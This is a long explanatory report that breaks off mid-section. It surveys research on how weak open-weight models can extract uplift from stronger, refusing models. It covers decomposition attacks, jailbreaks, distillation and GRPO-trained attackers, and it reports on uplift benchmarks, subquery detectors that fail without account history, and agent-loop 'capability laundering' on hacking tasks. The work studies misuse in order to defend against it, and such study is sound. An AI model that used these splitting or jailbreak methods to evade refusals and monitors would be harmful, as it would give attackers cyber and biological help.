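# Weak models exploiting stronger models through reinforcement learning and repeated queries

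## Why a weak model gains from a strong one

Developers keep most of the strongest large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, on their own servers and train them to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as breaking into a network or making a weapon. Other models, usually somewhat less capable, are available as files that anyone with suitable hardware can run, and some of these attempt whatever a user asks. Someone with a harmful goal can get much more help from using both kinds of model together than from either alone, because the strong model refuses tasks it could do and the weak model lacks the ability to do them.

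Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) explained in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many harmful tasks combine hard but innocent parts, which a strong model will do, with easy but malicious parts, which a weak model can do. When they split tasks this way just once, pairs of models succeeded far more often than either model alone. They regarded this result as a lower bound and predicted that two further arrangements, which they did not test, "will likely enable further misuse": a weak model working as an agent that calls the strong model repeatedly, and a weak model trained through reinforcement learning to exploit the strong one.

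In this report, a strong model is highly capable, and its provider has trained it to refuse requests it classifies as harmful. A weak model is less capable but complies with such requests, and it usually runs on the user's own machine.

### Open weights and removable refusals

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and then uses to compute its outputs. Users of an open-weight model can download its weights, while users of a closed model can only send requests through the developer's website or programming interface. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that once a developer publishes the weights, users can switch off any filter that came with the model, retrain it, and pass on copies that nobody can recall or monitor. People have already retrained thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

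Many open models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but this training gives little protection once the weights are public. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters, including five with extra defences against tampering, on nine kinds of tampering. For every model, at least one kind raised the score for harmful compliance above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

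Removing a model's refusals does not make it more capable. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) removed refusals from three sizes of one coding model and asked each to introduce a known type of flaw into safe code. The largest succeeded 88–97% of the time and the smallest 25–48%. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, found that the dangerous capability of Llama-3 models grew with model size once their safeguards were removed. A small model without refusals will therefore attempt harmful tasks but often fail at them, which gives its owner a reason to look for help elsewhere.

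*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) tested six models in September 2026 with 1,849 prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. A language model acting as judge counted a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The most permissive model, an open-weight release, produced violations on 44% of the prompts, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16% and the best two stayed under 1%. Each test was a single question with a single answer. Some responses that fell short of a violation may have been weak attempts rather than refusals, so the 44% probably understates how often the open model was willing to try.

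*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) measured models' willingness to comply separately from their success. It asked ten models to explain each of 430 software vulnerabilities, demonstrate it, and build a working attack, for a total of 1,290 requests per model. The three open-weight models refused zero, five and ten requests. Five of the seven closed models refused every request to demonstrate a vulnerability or build an attack.

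In those results, one closed model, GPT-6 Astra, refused all the demonstrations and attacks but only five of the 430 requests for an explanation. A model can therefore refuse the harmful end of a task and still provide the analysis that comes before it. Of the refusals recorded for closed models, 99.5% came from the provider's filters or an automatic switch to a different model, rather than from the model's own reply. An attacker is therefore dealing with a whole service, of which the model is one part.

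A "weak" model can still be capable. In the same study, the three open models succeeded 59–64% of the time on the risky requests whose results the researchers could check by machine. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months of 2025. An attacker gains from a strong model only on tasks that the strong model can do and the weak one can't.

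Not every open model complies with harmful requests as shipped. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models on requests for help with terrorism, and *Guardrails Under Test* reports that Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked among the safest, alongside Anthropic's Claude. But two models in the sample whose safety training had been deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

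### The threat model in symbols

Jones and colleagues formalized the idea of combining models as a small game, and both of their predictions are special cases of it.

Let M be the set of models the adversary can use. Each model m in M takes a prompt x and returns an output o = m(x). A test r decides what counts as success: r(o) = 1 if the output is the harmful thing the adversary wants, say a working malicious program, and r(o) = 0 otherwise. Play goes in turns. Before turn n there is a transcript τ of everything so far:

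τ = (m₁, x₁, o₁), …, (mₙ₋₁, xₙ₋₁, oₙ₋₁)

The adversary is a function a that reads the set of models, the transcript and the test, and picks the next model and the next prompt:

a(M, τ, r) = (mₙ, xₙ)

The chosen model answers with oₙ = mₙ(xₙ). The adversary wins if r(oₙ) = 1. Otherwise it moves again, and it loses after N unsuccessful rounds. When M contains a single model, or copies of one, the game reduces to the ordinary question of whether somebody can misuse that model.

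The adversary can use all of τ to choose its next move, while the model it calls receives only xₙ. The adversary needs just one output with r = 1, and the weak model may well write that output, so the adversary can succeed even if every answer from the strong model scores 0. The version of the paper that Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt published in 2025 defines a model as safe with respect to a task if it fails to accomplish that task itself, which is roughly what developers have traditionally tested for. By that definition, the adversary can succeed even if every model in M is safe.

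The definition of a so far allows the adversary to be an expert who writes the malicious program unaided and then asks a model to copy it out. The output would pass the test even though the models contributed nothing. So the question of what a combination of models adds makes sense only if the adversary is bounded, meaning unable to produce the harmful output on its own. Jones and colleagues describe two situations where that holds. The first is automation, where a person who wants the misuse to run unattended has to fix a single strategy in advance and cannot step in to solve the hard parts. The second is a future in which models surpass people, so that no human could have written the output. Their experiments mostly concern automation.

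When the adversary is a weak model, researchers can measure its limits by having it work alone. Uplift is then the success rate when M contains both models minus the success rate when M contains only the weak one.

### Both predictions as settings of the game

In the 2024 experiments, a was a recipe that people had written beforehand, and it followed the same few steps whatever answers came back. The first prediction is that the weak model itself will replace the recipe. This is an agent loop, a program in which a model repeatedly acts, sees the result and chooses its next action. At each turn, the weak model reads τ and decides whether to work on the task or put another question to the strong model. It can ask again if an answer turns out to be wrong or incomplete. N now matters a great deal because every extra round is a chance to repair an earlier mistake.

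Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft have since built such a system, described in *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026). They call the weak model the orchestrator because it alone has the full task, decides what to ask and combines the answers. The strong model, which they call the consultant, supplies expertise without being told what it is for.

The second prediction concerns improving the adversary while the game stays the same. The adversary has adjustable parameters θ (its weights, if it is a language model), and training changes them over many plays so that it wins more often. This requires a procedure for computing the reward r that someone can practically run thousands of times, which the formal model takes for granted. Such a procedure exists for a program that must break into a test machine, but it is much less clear that one exists for many other harms.

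### Reinforcement learning and the eight attempts

Reinforcement learning is training that makes a model's behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward. The thing under training is the policy, a rule that chooses the next action or text. For a language model the policy π gives a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. It builds that probability up as a product, one factor for each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. A reward R(y) scores the finished response, and training seeks the parameters that make the expected reward as large as possible:

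J(θ) = E[R(y)], with y drawn from π

To climb towards a higher J one needs its slope with respect to θ, and a standard identity called the policy gradient supplies it:

∇J(θ) = E[R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

The trainer samples responses from the policy, scores them, and shifts the policy's parameters so that each response becomes more probable in proportion to its score. The formula contains only the policy's own probabilities and the reward. If a strong model's answers help determine the reward, the trainer needs those answers but not the model's weights.

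Raw scores make for a noisy signal, because a reward of 1 means little without knowing whether 1 is usual. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline and use the remainder, the advantage. Older methods trained a second network to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without one. As *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) sets out the procedure, the policy produces a group of G responses to the same prompt, a checker scores each of them, and the group supplies its own baseline:

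Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update then makes responses with positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Clipping limits how much any one update gains from changing those probabilities.

Suppose a weak model makes eight attempts at a task, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure, and one attempt succeeds. The mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ 2.65, and each of the seven failures gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that this holds for any group. The success therefore has about seven times the weight of any single failure. If four of the eight attempts had succeeded, the advantages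 would be +1 and −1. A success gets more weight the rarer it is, which suits an attacker whose early attempts nearly all fail.

When scores depend only on the outcome, the method also gives every token in a response the same advantage, so training on a long, successful attempt reinforces its pointless steps as well as its useful ones.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. *F-GRPO* (2026) notes that the same thing happens when all attempts succeed. Some versions of GRPO include a penalty that holds the policy close to a reference model. According to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), only this penalty still affects the policy when all rewards are equal. It keeps the policy where it was and carries no information about the task.

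Silent groups are common even in ordinary training on questions with checkable answers. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports a run with 16 attempts per question in which nearly 45% of groups contained no correct answer early on and about 35% contained none at the end. Harder tasks produce more of these groups. A policy with a 10% chance of success per attempt will fail eight times in a row about 43% of the time, and one with a 1% chance will do so 92% of the time. Against a target that always refuses, every group fails, so anyone training an attacker has to solve this problem first. A policy learns most from GRPO on tasks where it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

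### Four ways to draw on a strong model

A weak model can benefit from a strong one in several ways. They are easy to confuse because all of them may involve many queries and some training, but they differ in what the strong model does.

In a decomposition attack, the weak model splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, called subqueries, and combines the strong model's answers elsewhere. The strong model follows its rules throughout. Jones and colleagues stress that such risks "persist even for systems that cannot be jailbroken", so better refusals do not remove them. If a trainer used reinforcement learning here, the reward would depend on whether the whole task succeeded.

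A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what it would normally refuse, so a weak model that jailbreaks a strong one gets the forbidden answer directly. A weak model can write such inputs, and training that rewards it based on the strong model's replies can make it better at writing them. Jones and colleagues concede that good jailbreaks might have beaten their combinations on some tasks, but argue that decomposition will remain available if jailbreaking becomes much harder or impossible. Russinovich and colleagues think jailbreaking has already started to get harder, since some kinds now seem to take more effort than they did.

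Directing has mostly had innocent uses so far. A small model learns to write plans, hints or sub-questions that make a large model perform better, and the large model does most of the work. In 2023, for instance, Juneja and colleagues trained a small model to break problems down for a larger one to solve. Such work breaks no rules, but it is relevant to misuse because it openly tests, on harmless tasks, whether a less capable model can learn to get more out of a more capable one. The second prediction depends on that ability.

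The last route, distillation, changes the weak model itself by training it on the strong model's outputs. A decomposition attack needs the strong model every time, so a provider can end the uplift by closing the account. After distillation, what the weak model has learned stays in its weights. The formal game does not quite cover this case because it treats the set M as fixed, and the retrained weak model is in effect a new member of M. Its owner can keep using it even if M contains no strong model.

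## Splitting a harmful task once between two models

The experiments behind the two predictions used the simplest kind of decomposition attack, a fixed procedure with no step for catching a bad answer. Jones and colleagues tested two versions, one in which a person divides the task and one in which the weak model does. They queried the models in April and May 2024. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the percentages are out of date, but later work has tried to measure the same effect with better tests.

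### A person divides the task

Some harmful tasks divide easily into a hard, harmless step and an easier, harmful one. For instance, an attacker might want to slip a program with a hidden security flaw into an open-source project and exploit it later. Producing one requires writing a working program and then adding the flaw. Jones and colleagues had a strong model write the working program, from a request that didn't mention a flaw, and had a weak model add the flaw.

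They tried this on 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, for 300 cases in total. The strong models were the three sizes of Anthropic's Claude 3 (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest), and the weak ones were five open-weight models from Meta and Mistral. An attempt counted as a success only if GPT-4 judged that the finished program would run as it stood and that someone could exploit the flaw.

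A pair of models might do better than one model only because the work happens in two steps. To check this, Jones and colleagues also had each model attempt the task alone, both from a single prompt and in the same two steps. The table gives the success rates in per cent. The last column shows how often the weak model refused to make the final edit to Opus's program.

| Weak model | Alone, one prompt | Alone, two steps | With Claude 3 Opus | Refused the edit |
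|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 45.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 83.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 | 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 | 0.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 | 0.0 |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it refused every time. Llama 2 70B reached 42.7% with Opus's help and at most 3.3% without it. When Llama worked alone in two steps, it refused only 3% of the time, so it failed for lack of skill. The two Mistral models, working alone, did worse in two steps than in one, so their gains came from Opus and not from splitting the task. Mixtral's gain was small, and with Haiku as its partner it did slightly worse (24.3%) than from a single prompt.

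A second experiment used image generators. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew a person in a scene, and a version of the open model Stable Diffusion 1.5 edited the picture to make the person nude. Jones and colleagues labelled the results themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one. The pair succeeded 14% of the time on ordinary activities, compared with 4% for the better single model. The rates were 30% and 2% on unrealistic settings, and 54% and 12% on yoga poses.

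### The weak model divides the task

Other tasks have no obvious harmless half. For these, Jones and colleagues had the weak model write three harmless tasks that resemble the harmful one. The strong model solved all three, and the weak model then attempted the original task with those solutions as worked examples. This takes five calls, three of them to the strong model. The method relies on language models usually doing better at a task after seeing similar ones solved, so the strong model does not need to write any part of the final product.

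The main test was a set of 130 hacking tasks, each asking for a single script, with GPT-4 again as the judge. Mixtral alone succeeded on 14 tasks (10.8%) from a single prompt and 11 (8.5%) with splitting. When Opus solved the related tasks, Mixtral succeeded on 28 (21.5%). Opus alone succeeded on two. Mistral 7B rose only from 2.3% to 5.4%, so a weak model seems to need some skill of its own to use the examples.

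Splitting a task can also work with a single model if that model refuses inconsistently. When Claude 3 Haiku wrote and solved the related tasks itself, its success rate rose from 3.8% to 10.8% and its refusal rate fell from 85% to 55%.

In the last experiment, the models wrote tweets meant to lower a particular user's opinion of a politician. No real users took part. GPT-4 read the posting history of an account from a Russian disinformation operation and predicted how its owner would react. With one user to influence, Mistral 7B succeeded 47.3% of the time from a single prompt, 68.0% when it split the task by itself, and 71.7% when it split the task with Opus. Most of the improvement came from splitting, and the 3.7 points added by Opus are about as large as the statistical error. With two users to influence at once, the rates were 17.7%, 25.3% and 33.7%, so adding Opus helped more on this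 harder version.

### Model graders and model-written tasks

GPT-4 judged everything except the images. Jones and colleagues had about 12,000 outputs to grade for the flawed programs alone. Hiring security experts to do this would have cost too much, and they admit that some of their own team struggled to assess the code without a model's help. They argue that an inaccurate grader would misjudge single models and pairs alike. They add that the same weak model writes the final hacking scripts and tweets, with or without help.

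That reply is less convincing for the flawed programs, because the pair's output there is mostly Claude's code with a small edit, and a grader that only reads code may reward it for looking professional. Still, such a bias would have to be very large to explain the difference between 3% and 43%, and the image experiment shows the same pattern with human judges.

Claude 3 Opus also wrote the programming problems, the flaws and the hacking tasks, and took part as a strong model. Jones and colleagues found these tasks well written but slightly less varied than a person's would be. Opus may also have an advantage on tasks it wrote.

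A more serious problem is that newer strong models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do not refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues published, according to *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025). An attacker has no reason to split a task that the strong model will do when asked. The 2024 results still hold for the Claude 3 models, which did refuse, but the same tasks cannot be used to measure how much splitting helps an attacker against newer models.

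### A measure of uplift

In the 2025 version of their paper, Jones and colleagues argue that a model's safety depends on how much it adds to what attackers already have. They reject defining a safe model as one that always refuses to produce harmful output. That definition would count a spell-checker as unsafe, because it corrects any text, and would count a new frontier model as safe even if its harmless answers let existing open models do things that nobody could do before.

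Brown and colleagues turned this into a measurement. Let T be a set of harmful tasks, and let r(T) be the share of them that a given method completes correctly. The uplift is

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the success rate when the attacker uses the strong model in some way, and r_weak is the success rate of the weak model asked directly. The attack may be a split, a jailbreak or a plain request. Uplift in this sense does not require the strong model to be cleverer. Brown and colleagues point out that an attacker who holds a copy of the very same weights still gains if the provider runs them a hundred times faster or connects them to better tools.

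The formula is only informative on tasks that the weak model fails on its own, so that uplift is possible, and that the strong model refuses, so that there is a safeguard to bypass. Most existing tests don't meet one of these conditions. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, for example, answered rather than refused more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge.

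Brown and colleagues therefore built their own questions. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions into more harmful ones on the same topics, and three filters then removed most of them:

1. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all had to choose the same answer, which became the answer key. This took 4,800 candidates down to 4,042.
2. Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet had to refuse the question, which left 1,227.
3. The weak models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B, had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 questions on biology.

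An appendix gives a total of 7,500 candidates over three rounds, but about 1% survived whichever total is used. The same process also produced 15 cybersecurity questions.

The third filter removed about 95% of the questions that Claude had refused. A weak model guessing at random among four options would have failed at least four of five runs on 63% of those questions. So the weak models could already answer most of the questions Claude refused, at least in multiple-choice form, and the benchmark measures uplift on the small remainder where they had room to improve.

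No biology expert checked the answer key. An answer counts as correct if three models agreed on it, one of which had written the question. However, Brown and colleagues show that scores on the 50 questions track ability in biology. Across ten models that seldom refuse, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a combined score from other biology tests, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions.

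### Results against seven strong models

As before, the weak model (here Qwen2.5-7B) wrote the subqueries, the strong model answered each one separately, and the weak model chose a final answer after seeing the replies. Brown and colleagues compared this attack with four jailbreak methods, allowing each method twelve calls to the strong model per question. The table shows the percentage of the 50 biology questions answered correctly. The last column shows an improved version of the attack, which used more subqueries and a model specially trained to write them.

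| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Splitting | Improved splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

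Plain splitting beat the best jailbreak only against GPT-5, the model that refused most. Improved splitting also beat it against o3 and GPT-4o. The comparison is a little unfair to splitting, because the jailbreak column shows the best of four methods, chosen after the results were known. Even so, the results suggest only that splitting holds up better than jailbreaking as refusals get stricter, not that it is the stronger attack in general.

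Strict models also refused many of the subqueries, evidently because subqueries written by a small model don't always look harmless. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the subqueries and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%. Across the strong models, the attack's success closely tracked the share of subqueries answered.

At the other end of the table, an attacker hardly needed an attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini answered most of the questions when asked outright, because the second filter had tested for refusals only by Claude. (The paper also puts o3's refusal rate above 90%, which is hard to square with its direct score of 31.3%.)

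GPT-5's uplift is about 20 points, although its score rises by 44, from 1.3% to 45.3%. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses everything scores zero, while random guessing among four options scores 25%. Brown and colleagues describe the weak model's own score as close to guessing, so the uplift is measured from 25%.

Even that may be slightly generous. In a control run without a strong model, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the subqueries, answered them itself and then chose, and it got between 28% and 33% right. The third filter may be part of the reason. A model that answers a question correctly half the time still has a 19% chance of failing it at least four times in five runs, so the weak model had merely been unlucky on some of the 50 questions. Compared with this control, GPT-5 added 12 to 18 percentage points.

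Guessing also inflates splitting's lead over jailbreaks. The splitting attack always ends with the weak model choosing an option, whereas a refused jailbreak scores zero. If every jailbreak miss was a refusal by GPT-5 and the jailbreaker guessed on those questions, the best jailbreak would rise from 18.7% to about 39% (18.7 plus a quarter of the remaining 81.3), and the lead would shrink from 27 points to about 6. This correction would not apply to an open-ended task, because nobody can guess a working protocol.

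Multiple choice also helps the attacker because the model that writes the subqueries is given the four options and can write a subquery about each, while a real task comes with no such list.

Each of the 50 questions is worth two points. The published margins of error are two or three points, but a new sample of 50 questions would move a score near 50% by about seven points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07). Differences of five points between methods therefore mean little. The gap between asking GPT-5 directly and splitting the task is far too large to be explained by sampling. The uplift was smaller on the 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them when asked directly.

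### Stronger models on either side

Jones and colleagues concluded that this kind of misuse grows as either model improves. Their evidence is stronger for improvements in the weak model. In the flawed-program test, Llama 2 13B did worse than the smaller 7B, which seems to contradict the claim, but it also refused far more often. When the weak model attempted the edit, the success rates with Opus work out to roughly 18% for the 7B model, 25% for the 13B and 43% for the 70B. This comparison is rough because a model may refuse hard cases more often than easy ones. Mixtral is an exception, since it was more skilled than Mistral 7B on the hacking scripts but made worse use of Opus's programs.

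Replacing Haiku with Opus helped Llama 2 70B much less than having a strong model at all, raising its score from 39.0% to 42.7%. The same change raised Mistral 7B from 42.0% to 49.7% and Mixtral from 24.3% to 31.3%, with errors of nearly three points on each figure. Llama 2 7B did one point worse with Opus.

Improving the weak model eventually removes the reason for the attack. Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test with larger open models in place of Qwen2.5-7B, using six subqueries per question:

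| Weak model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 73 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34 | 71 | 81 |

Qwen2.5-72B alone did much better than the 7B model with GPT-5's help (45–51%). On these questions, an attacker with the hardware for the larger model would have gained more by running it than by consulting GPT-5. GPT-5's help did not measurably improve Qwen3-235B's results. The large gains for Llama 3.1 405B are misleading because it refused many direct questions, and an attacker could remove those refusals instead of working around them. Total success was highest when both models were strong, but uplift depends on the gap between them.

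*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about the stronger model's role because it tests a wider range of model sizes. It used the same 14-billion-parameter model without refusals to split each of 600 harmful goals into five subqueries and to combine the answers, and varied only the model that answered. Four model judges compared the combined results in pairs and chose the one that would help more with the goal. Within the Qwen3 family (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and the Gemma 3 family (1 to 27 billion), the judges tended to prefer the results from larger models.

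The comparison also included OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-Chat. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of the subqueries outright and 19.2% in part, but it remained competitive because a partial refusal often leaves something usable. DeepSeek-Chat refused 11% outright and did comparatively poorly. These results rank the answering models against each other but do not measure uplift, because Liao and colleagues did not test the splitting model alone and, in the main experiment, did not submit the harmful requests undivided. The goals also range widely in seriousness, from making pathogens to cheating in an exam.

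Liao and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the trend as well. Let R be the chance that the combined answers amount to something forbidden, and R* the same chance if the answers came from an ideal model that had learned the distribution of its training data perfectly. Let Δ be the model's excess loss, meaning how far its predictions of whole answers fall short of the ideal on average (this is not the Δ of uplift). For k subqueries they prove that

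|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

As models improve, Δ shrinks, and the real risk must approach R*. If the training data contain the scattered ingredients of a harmful result, R* is above zero and a good enough model will supply them. But the bound is very loose. For example, if answers are 60 tokens long and the excess loss is 0.01 per token, Δ is 0.6. With five subqueries, the bound is √1.5 ≈ 1.2, which excludes nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The theorem also allows risk to fall as models improve, since a better model may approach a low R* from above.

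### More subqueries and a trained decomposer

Brown and colleagues varied the number of subqueries, using Mixtral 8x22B as the weak model and GPT-4.1 as the strong one. Accuracy on the refused questions rose with more subqueries, which cover more of the original question. The researchers also mapped the prompts by their internal representations in a small Llama model and found that prompts from finer splits lay closer to ordinary harmless questions.

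The benefit might have come from using more computation on each question. The same sweep on the original WMDP questions, which the strong model answers without refusing, tested this possibility. On those questions, splitting was less accurate than asking the strong model directly. This makes sense because the strong model receives only fragments and a weaker model has to put them together. Splitting therefore helps an attacker only when the strong model refuses the direct question.

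The other improvement was to train the decomposer, the model that writes the subqueries. Qwen2.5-7B learned to imitate how OpenAI's o3-mini split 700 exam questions into three, six or twelve parts. The questions were all harmless, so o3-mini had no reason to refuse them. Training took 40 minutes on eight data-centre GPUs.

With the trained decomposer and more subqueries, success rose from 52.0% to 68.8% against o3 and from 52.8% to 65.6% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It rose by about three to six points against the other models, except o3-mini, where it fell by 0.8 points. Because both changes were made together, these figures do not show how much the training alone contributed.

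What the decomposer learned was useful only when a strong model answered its subqueries, so the training did not simply make Qwen better at biology. In a separate check, Qwen answered the subqueries instead. The trained decomposer then scored 29.6%, 31.2% and 32.4% with three, six and nine subqueries, while the untrained one scored 27.6%, 29.2% and 33.2%.

The decomposer was trained by supervised learning on a teacher's examples, not by reinforcement learning. During training, it never queried the model it would later exploit, and it received no reward for successful attacks or penalty for refused subqueries. It therefore could not learn, for example, that o3 refuses one way of splitting a question less often than another. The prediction about reinforcement learning remained untested, but the result makes it more plausible by showing that a small model can be trained to split questions and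 that this skill carries over from harmless questions to harmful ones.

Brown and colleagues also tried jailbreaking the subqueries that the strong model refused. They tested this on an easier set of 126 questions, with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the strong model. Success rose from 84% to 87%, a small gain given that they expect jailbreak prompts to be easier to detect.

### Detecting the subqueries

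Brown and colleagues measured detection with the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Llama Guard 3, an open model for classifying unsafe text, scored 0.60 on single subqueries and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Training it on a fifth of the examples raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89. The test was demanding because the harmless prompts were subqueries from WMDP questions and dealt with similarly sensitive subjects.

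Results improved when the detector judged whole users instead of single prompts. For each user, the system kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts and gave them to a model together. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama 3 70B.

An AUC of 0.86 still means many false alarms when attackers are rare or most of what they send is innocent. At a setting that caught 90% of harmful users, between 13% and 19% of the flags were correct. Brown and colleagues list the remaining 81–87% as a false-positive rate, but in every row it equals one minus the precision, so it must be the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of innocent users flagged. Keeping a history helped a good deal. When one prompt in 400 was harmful, 18% of the account-level flags were correct, compared with 0.4% of the flags from the detector that judged each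 prompt separately.

The method assumes that a provider can trace all of an attacker's requests to one account. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) analyses what happens when requests cannot be grouped by attacker. Later monitors confirm the advantage of context, which *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found on all nine models it compared.

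## A weak agent that consults a strong model repeatedly

If the weak model splits a task into subqueries at the start, it has to choose them before it knows which answers it will need. Jones and colleagues predicted that an agent loop would accomplish more. In this loop, the weak model first tries a step by itself. If the step fails, it asks the strong model only for what is missing, tests the answer, and either continues or asks again.

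Being able to ask again can make a task much more likely to succeed. Suppose a task has five steps that must all be right, and each answer is right 80% of the time. A fixed split, which asks for each step once, succeeds 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. If the orchestrator notices every wrong answer and can ask once more, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole task 0.96⁵ ≈ 82%. This assumes that a second answer is as likely to be right as the first, and that mistakes are visible. Mistakes in hacking are often visible because a program that doesn't work usually fails at once, but a mistake in a laboratory protocol may stay hidden until somebody tries it.

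Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes an ordinary commercial feature that uses the same loop. One of Anthropic's smaller models carries out a task and consults the larger Claude Opus when it gets stuck. On a test of difficult web searches, the small model Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus as its adviser. The mid-sized Sonnet gained only 2.7 percentage points from consulting Opus on a coding test.

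Opus receives the shared context in that product, so it can plan the next steps and refuse if the task is harmful. An attacker has to hide the task from the strong model, so the weak model has to do the planning.

### Four conditions and a rule for choosing tasks

Russinovich and colleagues published the main study of the harmful version in September 2026, and they call the attack capability laundering. Their orchestrators were four open-weight models that did not refuse requests: Google's Gemma-4-31B and Gemma-4-12B, Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 were the consultants on the hacking tasks. Every consultation began a new session, so the consultant saw only the current question.

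The hacking tasks came from two benchmarks, each with 43 usable tasks. CyBench collects exercises from hacking competitions, where the solver must find a hidden string and submit it exactly. BountyBench uses known flaws in real software projects. A submitted attack counts only if it works on the flawed version and fails after the official fix. Both benchmarks can therefore grade submissions automatically, without using a model as a judge.

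If an orchestrator solves a task with a consultant's help, it might have solved the task anyway, or the credit might belong to the software around it. Russinovich and colleagues used four conditions to separate these explanations:

| Condition | Who attempts the task | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frontier | The strong model, under its provider's usual safeguards | The strong model can do the task |
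| Aligned frontier | The strong model, with an extra policy prompt | It refuses the task under a stricter policy |
| Tools only | The orchestrator with its supporting software | The weak model fails without a consultant |
| With consultant | The same orchestrator and software, plus consultations | Whether consultation changes the result |

The supporting software runs the orchestrator's commands, helps the orchestrator recover from formatting errors and keeps notes. The last two conditions both use this software, so its benefits do not count towards uplift.

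Each condition allowed up to three attempts per task. Write S(t) = 1 if at least one attempt solves task t, and S(t) = 0 otherwise. A task is a candidate if the first three conditions come out as the table requires:

S_raw(t) = 1, the strong model explicitly refuses t under the extra policy, and S_tools(t) = 0

The measure of uplift is the share of the candidate set C that the orchestrator solves with a consultant:

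U = (number of tasks in C with S_assist(t) = 1) / (number of tasks in C)

Each combination of orchestrator, consultant and benchmark has its own candidate set. The weak model's recorded success without help on that set is zero by construction, so U equals the uplift Δ that Brown and colleagues defined.

The rule excludes tasks that the strong model could not solve, so the study could not detect the two models together solving a task that neither could solve alone. It also excludes tasks that the orchestrator solved alone, so the study could not detect bad advice causing the orchestrator to fail on them.

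### The added policy prompt

In the raw condition, the strong models solved many tasks even with the providers' own safeguards on. GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 CyBench tasks and 23 of the 43 BountyBench tasks, and Opus solved 25 and 14. By the candidate rule, the strong model had already completed every candidate task when asked directly, so an attacker would not have needed the weak model.

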